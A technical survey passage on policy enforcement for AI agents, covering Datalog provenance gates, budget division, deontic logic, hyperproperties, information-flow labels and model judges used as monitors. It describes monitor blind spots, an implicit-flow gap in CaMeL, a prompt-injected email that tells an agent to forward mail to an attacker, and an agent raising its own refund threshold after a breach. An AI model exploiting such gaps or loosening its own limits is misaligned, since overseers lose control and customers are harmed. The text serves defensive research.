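Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built Forge, a gate whose rules can refer to where an action came from. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a program derives new facts from known ones. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". R3 could read:

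```
InHistory(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
InHistory(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, d), InHistory(d, e).

Approved(a, o, x) :- InHistory(a, e), ManagerApproval(e, o, x).

Deny(a) :- Refund(a, o, x), x > 200, not Approved(a, o, x).
```

Consider a run in which the approval reaches one agent and another agent pays:

| Event | Who | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Manager | Approves $350 on order 5160 | |
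| e2 | Lead agent | Asks the sub-agent to pay | e1 |
| e3 | Sub-agent | Proposes `issue_refund(5160, 350)` | e2 |

The first rule puts e1 in the history of e2. The second rule, which is recursive, puts e1 in the history of e3 because e3 depends on e2. Forge can then derive `Approved` for the proposed refund, so it does not derive `Deny`. The same two rules would work for a chain of ten agents. Without recursion, the author would need a separate rule for each length of chain.

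Palumbo and colleagues tested a stricter rule on MALADE, a system in which several agents look for evidence that a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One agent, DrugAgent, delegates questions to another, FDAHandler, which queries a US government database of drug labels. The rule allows a query only if the user has the role `fda-access` and the supervisor has approved the current session of FDAHandler. When DrugAgent delegates its first question, Forge blocks FDAHandler's query and returns the reason. FDAHandler then registers its request, receives a confirmation and retries the query successfully. When DrugAgent delegates another question, a new session starts. FDAHandler must then register again, because the earlier approval applies only to the old session, even if it appears in the new session's history.

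The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without Forge and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with Forge and 59.4 seconds without it. The experiment shows that Forge can make agents get approval before they run a query, but it does not test whether the supervisor approved the right requests.

Forge's graph includes edges for influence that may not have occurred, because it treats a language model's message as depending on everything in the model's input. Palumbo and colleagues call these extra edges conservative because they can cause more blocking, as they do under a rule that blocks actions with secret data in their history. Under R3, however, an extra edge can allow a refund by linking it to an unrelated approval. The version of R3 above avoids most of this problem by requiring the approval to match the refund's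 order and amount.

Datalog also treats any fact it cannot derive as false. This is safe for `not Approved`, where a lost approval leads to a refusal, but unsafe for `not Revoked`, where a lost revocation message lets the refund go through. An author can avoid this by requiring positive evidence that the approval is still valid, which short expiry times and renewal provide. Rules about an action's history are also a poor fit for single-use approvals, because the current call's history does not include a payment that another sub-agent made in parallel with the same approval. The payment service therefore still needs a shared list of spent approvals.

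On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, Forge raised the average success of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail, although one model did slightly worse in each domain. LeanGuard slightly lowered success on the same benchmark. The two evaluations used different policies and models, so their results are weak evidence about the languages themselves.

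If a shop replaced the manager with a second agent running the same model as the first, the second agent's approval would probably be worth very little. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested how independent two agents are in 18,000 runs of a two-agent handoff. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this dependence significantly, but also changing the vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

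### What current policy languages lack

Tallam lists five requirements that languages such as Cedar and Rego do not meet without extension:

- Rules must be able to refer to the whole chain of delegation, for example to require that every link hold the right to issue refunds.
- Rules must be able to remove a right for the rest of a session, for example the right to send external mail once the agent has read a fraud file.
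- A decision must have more possible outcomes than "allow" and "deny". Tallam proposes pausing, escalating to someone with more authority, narrowing the agent's rights, modifying the action, deferring it until a condition holds, and rolling back.
- Rules must be able to depend on what happened earlier in the session.
- One decision must translate into instructions for the network, the identity system, the device and the data store. These four, together with the component that decides, are the "five planes" of the title.

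The list is useful, but existing tools already cover more of it than it suggests. Forge handles chains, and LeanGuard and Agent-C handle history. A Rego policy can inspect a chain if the request includes it, and can return structured data as well as yes or no. A compiler could handle the translation for the four planes, so it need not appear in the language. The request for richer outcomes is the most convincing, because an agent that learns only "no" often fails to find an alternative. Rollback is the least realistic request, since some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Tallam accepts this and wants policies to classify in advance which actions the system can undo. The paper argues for its guarantees informally, tests only the core of a policy engine, and leaves the design of a language to others.

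### Dividing a budget

Limiting each delegate to a subset of the delegator's rights does not enforce a limit on a total amount, such as a budget. If a lead agent may spend $200 and lets two sub-agents spend $200 each, neither exceeds the lead agent's authority, but together they can spend $400. The budget has to be divided between them, unlike rights that several agents can hold in full at once.

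Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, provide rules for dividing it. Their main concern is the cost of running agents. They cite a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A contract in their framework lists inputs, outputs, skills, resources, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. When an agent delegates, the budgets *bⱼ* of the sub-agents may not add up to more than its own budget *B*. One way to divide the budget is in proportion to the estimated difficulty *ωⱼ* of each part, after holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%:

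$$b_j = \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_k \omega_k}\,(B - B_{\text{reserve}})$$

Suppose a budget of 100,000 tokens has 10,000 held in reserve and the rest divided among a researcher, an analyst and a reporter with weights of 4, 3 and 2. They receive 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the researcher finishes after using 25,000, its remaining 15,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 25,000 tokens for any agent that runs short.

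In 50 trials of a three-agent pipeline with a 100,000-token budget, the allocations never exceeded the total, because the software checks the sum before it issues the contracts. Consumption is harder to control, because the token count for a model call is available only after the call returns. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the system halted it. In the division above, an overrun of that size would exceed the whole reserve, and the total could reach 106,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge this limit and claim full control only over budgets that span several calls.

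The same scheme works better for refunds, because the amount is an argument of the call and a gate can refuse the call before it runs. It is also another way to stop the two sub-agents from paying $600 under a $500 limit. If the customer has already received $300, the lead agent can give each sub-agent $100 of the remaining $200, so neither needs to read a shared total. However, a legitimate refund of $150 then fails until one sub-agent returns its share.

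### Duties and who bears them

A gate can enforce permissions by blocking every action they don't cover. A duty requires an action, so its author also has to specify who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't.

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) defines when a trace satisfies or violates obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and proves that no trace does both. A trace may also have done neither so far, which is the usual case for duties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a monitor, ContrAgent, that reports this intermediate condition by marking each contract as idle, active or failed during the run. A duty to answer a refund request would be idle before any request, active while the customer waits, and failed once a deadline passes without an answer.

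A ContrAgent contract also separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, the agent may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. This separation helps investigators assign blame. If the service supplied the wrong limit, they should start with the service.

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems (groups of software agents subject to norms) have long distinguished making a violation impossible from punishing it afterwards. Ye and Tan draw on this work and note that punishment has little effect on an agent that disappears when its task ends. Their system halts the agent and attributes the failure to the orchestrator that allocated the budget. For the same reason, a duty that outlasts the conversation must belong to the payment service or a named employee,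 much as a deadline for R7 needs a separate timer.

### When an agent has already broken a rule

Suppose the shop extends R3: never issue a refund above $200 without approval, but if one is issued anyway, report it within an hour. The second clause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only because someone has violated another one. A gate should make such refunds rare, but a bug, a forged approval or a payment route that bypasses the gate can still let one through.

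Let *u* be the event of an unapproved refund and *r* a report. An author might write both clauses as temporal formulas and join them:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg u \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,(u \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 1\text{h}}\, r)$$

In every run that satisfies the first clause, *u* never happens, so the second clause is true whatever the agent reports. The whole formula therefore accepts exactly the same runs as **G** ¬*u* alone, and the reporting duty adds nothing:

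| Run | Verdict of the joined formula | What the shop needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $350 with approval | Satisfied | The agent complied |
| Refund without approval, report after 40 minutes | Violated | There was a breach, and the agent repaired it |
| Refund without approval, no report | Violated | There was a breach, and the agent left it unrepaired |

A verifier that assumes the gate works would also "prove" that an agent meets its reporting duty even if the agent has no means of reporting. If the monitor stops a run at the first violation, it stops the agent just when the agent must report.

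Dropping the first clause is worse, because the remaining formula accepts an unapproved refund with a prompt report just as it accepts an approved refund. The agent can then ignore the manager as long as it reports promptly. The simplest solution is to keep the two clauses as separate rules with separate verdicts, but then the specification doesn't rank the second run below the first and above the third.

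### Chisholm's puzzle

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has dealt with this problem for decades. In the standard version, *Op* means that *p* is true in every ideal situation, one in which everyone does what they ought to do. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this version cannot represent ordinary contrary-to-duty rules. His example was a man who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them he is coming, but ought not to tell them if he is not going. A version for the shop, where *a* means that the refund has approval and *r* that the agent files an incident report, is:

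1. The refund ought to have approval: *Oa*.
2. It ought to be that if the refund has approval, the agent files no incident report: *O*(*a* → ¬*r*).
3. If the refund has no approval, the agent ought to file a report: ¬*a* → *Or*.
4. The refund has no approval: ¬*a*.

Any manager would find these statements sensible, but in standard deontic logic they are inconsistent. Statements 1 and 2 together imply *O*¬*r*, and statements 3 and 4 imply *Or*, so the agent both ought to report and ought not to.

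Rewriting the third statement as *O*(¬*a* → *r*) removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty, because it now follows from the first. Approval exists in every ideal situation, so "if there is no approval, then…" is true there whatever comes next. By the same reasoning, the agent ought to pay itself a bonus if there is no approval. The joined temporal formula has the same defect. Rewriting the second statement as *a* → *O*¬*r* also fails, since it then follows from the fact that there was no approval.

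The most common repair makes obligations conditional from the start. *O*(*r* | ¬*a*) means that among the situations without approval, the best are those with an incident report. This requires ranking situations instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. Approval with no report ranks first, then no approval with a report, then no approval and no report. The four statements become consistent, and the ranking matches the three runs in the table. Logicians still disagree about when a conditional obligation becomes an actual one. If the logic allows every plausible inference of this type, the contradiction returns.

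Another repair assigns the duties to different times. The agent ought to get approval before the payment and to report afterwards, so the two duties never apply at the same moment. This suits the refund rule, but it fails when the breach and the remedy coincide, as in "the log must contain no health data, and any health data in it must be encrypted".

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo instead proposed chains of duties, in which each duty takes effect when someone violates the one before. For the shop, the chain could be "get approval; otherwise report within an hour; otherwise the auditor freezes refunds". This is probably the best model for an agent language, because it resembles how companies already write policies and lets a monitor report how far down the chain a run has gone. It also distinguishes breaches from exceptions, since an unapproved refund that no exception covers is still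 a violation even if the agent reports it on time.

### Recovery and its limits

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes recovery part of the specification. It adapts Design by Contract, a programming method that sets explicit conditions for each component's use and results. A contract has four parts: preconditions, invariants, governance policies on matters such as tools and spending, and recovery. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues give the definitions in full, including formulas that the first paper withheld under a patent claim that no longer stands.

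Invariants and policies are either hard or soft. One violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract. For a soft constraint, a recovery map gives a sequence of corrective actions. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of soft constraints that hold at step *t* of a session with last step *T*. Provided the preconditions hold, the contract requires

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[\forall t:\; C(t) < 1-\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' \in \{t,\ldots,\min(t+k,T)\}:\; C(t') \ge 1-\delta\bigr] \;\ge\; p$$

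With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, an agent that breaks two constraints at step 12 scores 0.8 and must get back to 0.9 by step 15. It must recover within this window in a share *p* of sessions. Hard constraints have no recovery window.

This definition works for lapses of tone or format, but it doesn't capture the duty to report. The recovery map covers only soft constraints, so if R3 is hard, the contract specifies no response to an unapproved refund. If R3 is soft, the agent can count as recovered without reporting the refund. The score at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, so "this action is not an unapproved refund" becomes true again as soon as the agent does something else. To require a report, the author would have to write a condition on the state instead, such as "no unapproved refund is waiting for a report".

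Another danger is that a system recovers by relaxing the limit it has exceeded. Marín and Chaudhary argue that automatic adjustments should only ever tighten restrictions, because otherwise an attacker can induce the system to loosen them. Their controller can only lower its current limits or stop the agent. Bhardwaj's recovery map returns actions rather than new limits, so the objection doesn't apply to every use of it, but the definition allows an action that edits the policy. An agent with access to the shop's settings could respond to an unapproved $350 refund by raising the threshold to $400, and its score would return to normal.

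The objection is right that an agent may not loosen its own limits, because it would be giving itself authority that nobody delegated to it. But if the limits can only tighten, repeated false alarms may eventually leave a harmless agent able to do very little. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their controller always has a permitted option, but only because stopping the agent counts as one, and they leave experiments to future work. A person with the necessary authority therefore has to be able to restore the limits from outside the system.

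### Conflicting instructions

An agent receives instructions from its model's developer, the operator that runs it (here the shop) and the user. Suppose the shop has two rules: refunds go to the original payment method, and if that card is closed, they go to a gift card on the customer's profile. A customer with a closed card asks for the money on a relative's card.

Strict priority ranks the sources of instructions. The Model Spec's chain of command works roughly like this, with defaults that lower levels may change. The shop's rules outrank the customer's request, so the agent may not use the relative's card. This method is simple and hard to talk an agent out of, but it can't choose between two rules from the same source. It also lets a trivial high-level rule override an important lower-level request. If the shop has told the agent always to answer in English, a customer who reads only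 Spanish may never learn that the refund has failed.

Specificity, a principle lawyers have long used, settles the conflict between the shop's two rules because closed cards are a special case of all cards. It gives no answer when neither rule's condition includes the other's. If regular customers get immediate refunds and refunds above $200 wait for approval, a regular customer who is owed $350 falls under both rules. Specificity is also unsafe for resolving conflicts between rules from different sources, since a customer can always write an instruction narrower than the shop's rule, such as "for order 4821 only, skip the return check".

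Defeasible logic makes the ranking explicit. A defeasible rule holds unless another applicable rule defeats it, and the author states which rule wins:

```
r1: refund(o)                  => original_method(o)
r2: refund(o), card_closed(o)  => gift_card(o)
r2 > r1
```

If two applicable rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the usual versions draw neither conclusion, and the agent can pass the case to a manager. The author can combine all three methods by ranking rules first by source, then by specificity, and then individually where those don't settle the order. The main risk is that a new fact can overturn a conclusion after the agent has acted on it. If news of the closed card arrives a minute after the payment, the ranking no longer helps, so a gate should also require the agent to check the card before the payment.

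AgentBound combines judgements from three authorities without ranking them: the delegation that the agent acts under, a "constitution" signed by the agent's owner, and a contract from the site where the action takes place. The strictest judgement applies, together with all the conditions and obligations that the three impose. For example, the delegation might permit a $350 refund, while the constitution requires a manager's review and the site requires the customer's consent because the payment is irreversible. The agent then needs both the review and the consent. The order of the judgements makes no difference, and no authority can loosen another's restrictions.

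This works for permissions because refusing is usually safe, but it works less well for duties. One authority might oblige the agent to explain to the customer why a refund is on hold, while another obliges it to keep a fraud check confidential. Neither obligation is stricter than the other, and Kaul and colleagues let an action proceed only when the agent has met all its obligations. If explaining the delay means revealing the fraud check, the agent can never meet both, and staying silent breaches the duty to explain. Whoever writes the rules has to rank the two duties or name a person who decides.

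## Rules that compare one run with another

R4 forbids the shop's offers from depending on a health note in the customer's file. A gate can check whether the agent had the right to make an offer, but no single trace shows what the offer depended on. Suppose a customer's parcel arrived six days late, and the shop lets the agent offer a voucher of $20 to $50 in such cases. Here are two possible runs with the same customer, order and request:

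| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer(7731)` returns a file without a health note | `get_customer(7731)` returns the same file with a note about a chronic illness |
| 2 | `get_order_details(5302)` shows a parcel six days late | The same |
| 3 | `offer_voucher(7731, 50)` | `offer_voucher(7731, 20)` |

Both offers are within the permitted range, and a manager who read either trace alone would find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the traces are compared, because the inputs differ only in the note and the offer changed with it. This reasoning assumes that the agent always responds to the same input in the same way. Most agents don't, but it is easier to state the rule first for one that does.

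### Hyperproperties and noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Each member is the complete set of runs of one acceptable system, so a system *T* satisfies a hyperproperty *H* exactly if *T* ∈ *H*. Some of their examples don't concern secrets, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs. This limit is a hyperproperty because a slow response in one run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

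Some hyperproperties have small counterexamples. *H* is a 2-safety hyperproperty if at most two finite traces are enough to prove any violation:

$$T \notin H \;\Rightarrow\; \exists M:\; |M| \le 2 \,\wedge\, M \le T \,\wedge\, \forall T'\,(M \le T' \Rightarrow T' \notin H)$$

Here *M* is a set of finite traces, and *M* ≤ *T* means that each trace in *M* is the beginning of some run of *T*. For an ordinary safety property, one such trace is enough to show a violation. For R4, runs A and B up to step 3 together form a counterexample, because any agent that can produce both violates the rule, whatever else it does.

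The standard hyperproperty is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. R4 has the same form because it forbids one input from influencing one output, though it is not about secrecy, since the customer already knows about the illness.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. In HyperLTL, R4 is

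$$\forall \pi\,\forall \pi':\;\; \pi[0] =_{\mathit{rest}} \pi'[0] \;\rightarrow\; \pi =_{\mathit{offer}} \pi'$$

where π and π′ are any two runs of the agent. The first half requires their starting states to agree on everything except the health note, including the rest of the file, the order and the customer's request. The second half requires the runs to agree on the offer at every position.

"At every position" is too strict for an agent. If the agent looks up the order twice in one run and once in the other, the same offer comes one step later in the first run, which violates the formula. Clarkson and colleagues align such runs by letting them repeat states. For R4, comparing the final offers of completed conversations is simpler.

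### What may influence the result

R4 may still forbid too much. Suppose the note says the customer is recovering from surgery and can't carry parcels. The shop would want the agent to offer free home collection, but the formula forbids this if the agent would not make the same offer without the note. Password checkers have a similar problem, because they have to reveal whether a guess is correct. Security researchers call such a permitted release declassification, and the specification has to state exactly what it covers.

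Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, write such rules with two functions. *D* extracts the part of the private information that may influence the result, and α extracts the part of the result that matters. For any two runs *t* and *t*′, the rule is

$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

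where low(*t*) is the ordinary input, hi(*t*) the private information, and obs(*t*) what the agent discloses or offers.

For the shop, *D* could reduce the note to a yes or no answer to whether the customer needs home collection. But if one rule with this *D* covers the whole offer, it also allows the agent to give a smaller voucher to everyone who needs collection. The shop therefore needs two rules, one for collection that releases the yes or no, and one for vouchers that releases nothing.

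The choice of α matters just as much. If α records only that the agent offered a voucher, a $20 voucher and a $50 voucher count as the same result. If it records the exact wording of the message, almost any two runs will differ. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing *D* and α for a realistic task can take substantial human judgement.

### Running two copies side by side

Self-composition checks a 2-safety rule by treating two copies of a system as one larger system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every 2-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds to an ordinary safety property of the pair, so an invariant can prove it. Suppose ordinary code calculates vouchers from the number of days a parcel was late, and two copies of it start with files that differ only in the health note. The invariant is that both copies have the same number of days and the same voucher. Every step preserves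 it because no step reads the note.

A language model has no such steps to inspect. The PocketFlow proof avoided this problem by allowing the model to return any action, but that doesn't work for R4, because two copies that may return any action may also return different vouchers. Searching all the states of the pair is not realistic either. The algorithm of Clarkson and colleagues takes time exponential in the size of the program, which they call impractical for real programs, even without considering language models.

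The remaining option is to compare actual runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents monitors for a fixed number of runs in parallel and for runs that arrive one after another. Such a monitor must store the traces it has seen and repeatedly check the growing set (*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, 2021). *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) describes enforcers that correct a system's output when it would break a rule across sessions. An enforcer could raise the voucher in run B to $50 to match run A, but if run B came first, the enforcer would lower the healthy customer's voucher to $20.

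A monitor for the shop would rarely find a pair of traces to compare, because two real customers almost never have the same file, order and request apart from a health note. This is probably a bigger problem than storage. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that constructs the missing trace with a function that the specification's author supplies. For R4, this function could delete the note and run the agent again in a copy of the shop's systems, where issuing a voucher has no real effect.

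### Why watching one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues show what happens when a monitor doesn't make such comparisons. In their main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may reveal when the user is free or busy, but the reasons must not influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each offer is proper on its own.

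Some rules require only that a system's runs agree with each other. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. Any single run *t* agrees with itself, so a system whose only possible run is *t* complies, and flagging *t* would be a false alarm. This is true of every run, so the monitor can never flag anything. The argument does not depend on how the monitor decides, so a more capable model in the same position would do no better.

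"Never" is a demanding condition, however. Suppose the agent writes, "Because of your illness, we can only offer you $20." By the proof's standard, flagging this message would be a false alarm, because an agent that sent it to every customer would comply with the rule. A shop should accept the risk of a false alarm in such a case. The theorem matters most when an agent's messages give no sign of what influenced it.

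To test models as monitors, the researchers had nine of them judge the calendar example. They wrote ten versions with different slots, reasons and wording, and presented each three times. The judges first saw the actions of one run at a time, and then both runs together. The table shows in how many of the 30 cases each judge objected:

| Judge | Harmless control, one run at a time | Calendar violation, one run at a time | Open breach, one run at a time | Calendar violation, both runs together |
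|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Each of the six others | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Every judge blocked the open breach, an action that forwarded data to an outsider, every time, so the judges weren't simply approving everything. Kimi's three objections look like general caution, since it also objected to a harmless run. Llama's result shows that a judge can be given both runs and still miss the difference. The repetitions add little evidence, because the judges ran at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable. The researchers also report no false-alarm rate for the paired test. A judge that objected whenever two runs differed would have scored 30 out of 30, even though some differences are innocent.

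A second experiment concerned a rule that a single-run monitor can enforce. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, which an agent could exceed through a series of individually acceptable disclosures. An agent running on Qwen3-30B did this in 22 of 60 runs without a guard. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose left 20 violations, while one that added up the disclosures left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. The first guard failed because it kept no total. More memory of the run can fix that, as with the daily limit in R1, but would not help with the calendar rule. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the consent limit even without a guard, so how often these violations occur depends heavily on the model.

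### Agents that choose at random

Suppose the refund agent ignores the health note and picks $20 or $50 at random for each customer, with equal probability. It complies with the spirit of R4, but two runs will differ half the time, and that difference violates the HyperLTL formula. A difference between one pair of runs, like the one in the calendar example, therefore proves influence only if the agent doesn't act randomly.

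Requiring only that every offer possible without the note is also possible with it would be too weak, because the note could still change how likely each offer is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule about possible outputs. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, its output equals the secret two-thirds of the time.

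The rule should instead concern probabilities. Let *Y* be the relevant part of the offer and *H* the private information that the specification does not release. Then R4 requires

$$Y \perp H \;\mid\; \mathrm{low},\, D(\mathrm{hi})$$

If the ordinary input and the released information are fixed, the probability of each offer must not depend on the rest of the note. HyperLTL has no operators for probabilities, but other researchers have since defined a logic that does.

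Checking this rule requires many runs. If the agent offers $50 to 50% of customers without a note and 30% of those with one, a standard statistical test needs about 90 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 33% and 30%, it needs roughly 3,800 of each. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite sample can settle the question for every possible agent, because a dependence can always be too small for the sample to detect. A usable version of R4 therefore has to state a tolerance, such as a difference of at most three percentage points, and the confidence level the test must reach.

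### Four remedies and their costs

Pandey and colleagues conclude that detecting such violations requires accepting false alarms, auditing the agent offline with paired runs, or comparing runs during operation. Withholding the private fact can prevent the violation.

The usual approach is to label data and accept some false alarms. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. When the agent combines data, the result gets the strictest of the labels, and a policy checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft has included Fides in its agent framework as an experimental feature. If the shop labels health notes private and lets `offer_voucher` run only when the agent has read nothing private, the agent can't make any offer after reading the note, including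 the $50 voucher it would have offered anyway. Microsoft acknowledges this problem in its documentation and notes that one untrusted message affects the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it.

Labels can also miss violations, because they follow data more easily than decisions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a gap in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program that calls the tools. This is a simpler version for the shop:

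```
eligible = True
if customer.health_note:
    eligible = False
if eligible:
    offer_voucher(50)
```

CaMeL marks a variable as private only when the running program assigns private data to it or changes it inside a branch that depends on private data. For a healthy customer, the program skips the third line, so `eligible` stays public and the offer goes through. For a customer with a note, there is no offer to block. The result depends entirely on the note, but the monitor never blocks anything. Fides guarantees only "explicit secrecy", which covers private data that the agent passes on but not all the ways in which private data can influence its decisions.

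Garby and colleagues closed this gap with a small programming language for agents. They proved that, apart from exceptions the programmer declares, protected data cannot change the probabilities of an agent's public results, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. Their agent was tested on a set of banking tasks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate.

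An offline audit produces fewer false alarms but takes many runs, and its result applies only to the model and situations it covered. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the calendar task, changing only the hidden reason for a busy slot, and found no violation in 80 trials. An early analysis had reported a statistically significant leak, but they read the messages and found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. The reported leak came from an error in α, where their software had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasings.

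Comparing runs during operation protects actual customers, but each check requires at least one more run. If the agent acts randomly, one extra run is also weak evidence, and a statistical test may need thousands, which is too many to run in the middle of a conversation. For most shops, live comparison is probably worthwhile only for rare and important decisions.

Withholding the note from whatever chooses the voucher is usually the best remedy for R4. If the model receives the same input with and without the note, the note can't change the probabilities of its offers. Fides supports this by storing private data in variables that the main model can't read. A practical way to implement *D* is to have a second model without tools read the note and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no to home collection. With policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model, Fides completed 8% more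 tasks on average than a basic agent, because hidden data doesn't restrict later calls. With policy checks off, the extra machinery lowered success by 6.3%. Withholding the note also prevents the agent from putting it to good use. For example, the agent can't give a sick customer more time to return a parcel unless *D* releases that need too.

### Fairness and untrusted text

Many fairness rules have the same form as R4, with sex, religion or ethnic origin in place of the health note. But holding everything else in the file fixed creates a loophole. If the file shows that the customer bought a wheelchair last year, the agent can infer an illness and lower the voucher without using the note. The formula permits this because the purchase is the same in both runs. Withholding the note doesn't prevent this. The author can add purchase history to the private information, but then has to decide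 which purchases may still influence an offer, since a loyalty discount also depends on purchases.

Another type of fairness rule compares groups. It might require that customers with and without health notes receive equal vouchers on average. This rule catches the wheelchair case, but it also flags differences with legitimate causes, such as one group's parcels arriving later. Like the limit on average response time, it applies to all runs together. No finite number of conversations can prove a permanent violation, because later offers can always make the averages equal again, so the shop would have to set a period, such as a month, over which the averages must match.

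A rule that requires independence from untrusted text is the reverse of a rule that protects secrets. *SPA* (2026), a system for securing agents that keep data between requests, describes the two as complementary: secrets should not reach unauthorised recipients, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy input. Barke and Murali list a rule that output must not depend on the content of a marked untrusted source, and suggest HyperLTL for it. They had not found this exact rule in other work on agents, though they see it as a natural extension. Here too, whoever writes the rule has to state which influences are allowed. For example, an agent has to use a customer's untrusted email to find out which order to refund, but the email should not be able to change the return policy.

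*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) approximates the comparison with a model that acts as a judge. Before each sensitive action, the judge is given a history in which neutral text replaces one source, and it predicts whether the agent would still take the action. In one example, an email claims that a new policy requires the agent to forward all mail to an attacker's address. Without that email the agent would not forward anything, so the system raises an alert. This takes only one extra model call per sensitive action, but the judge predicts the second run rather than observing it, and its stated confidence is not a calibrated probability. Replacing one source at a time can also miss an attack. If two emails contain the same false policy, the agent would still forward the mail after either one is replaced, so neither would appear to be the cause.

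## Words that only a fallible judge can interpret

A program can check R4 by comparing the vouchers from two runs. R5, which forbids sending personal data to an unapproved address, concerns a single message. A program can look up the address in a list, but no fixed procedure decides what counts as personal data. Suppose the agent writes to a courier who isn't on the list: "The lady with the guide dog on Mill Lane would like her parcel collected before noon." The message has no name, phone number or house number, but anyone who lives on Mill Lane would know who she is.

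### Ways to interpret "personal data"

The method that takes the least computation is to search for patterns such as phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses. A pattern search always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses identifying descriptions such as "the lady with the guide dog" and blocks messages that contain the shop's own phone number.

Another method is to give the data a typed field, with a fixed list of permitted values. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, present a gate that turns each action into a record of such fields. One of their example rules is close to R5:

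```
data.sensitivity = confidential
  AND recipient.affiliation = external  =>  refuse
```

Software can copy some fields, such as the type of action, directly from the trace. For free text, a small language model fills in the field, or writes "unknown" if it can't determine the value. The same record always leads to the same decision, and a verifier checks that no two rules give opposite decisions on one record. But these guarantees don't cover how the model fills in the record. If the model marks the message about the guide dog as public, the rule will let that message through every time. A message marked "unknown" doesn't match the rule either, so the rule's author has to decide separately how to handle it.

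Barke and Murali also describe systems in which a language model writes a program that implements the predicate. Developers can read and test such a program, but it depends on guesses about the data. When Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien, one generated predicate searched for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it works best on cases that resemble them. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content. On 60 labelled tool calls, it caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted calls. On items from AgentDojo, where the violations are tasks that an attacker wants the agent to carry out, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%.

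The most flexible option is a model as judge. Sapien lets a policy ask a judge one yes-or-no question about particular values, for example whether an email faithfully summarises a file. The judge sees only those values and not the whole run, which gives an attacker fewer chances to influence it. R5 could read:

```
send_email(to=PREDICATE(approved))
  + send_email(body=PREDICATE(no_personal_data))
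```

Here `+` means "or", `approved` looks up the address, and `no_personal_data` asks the judge about the text.

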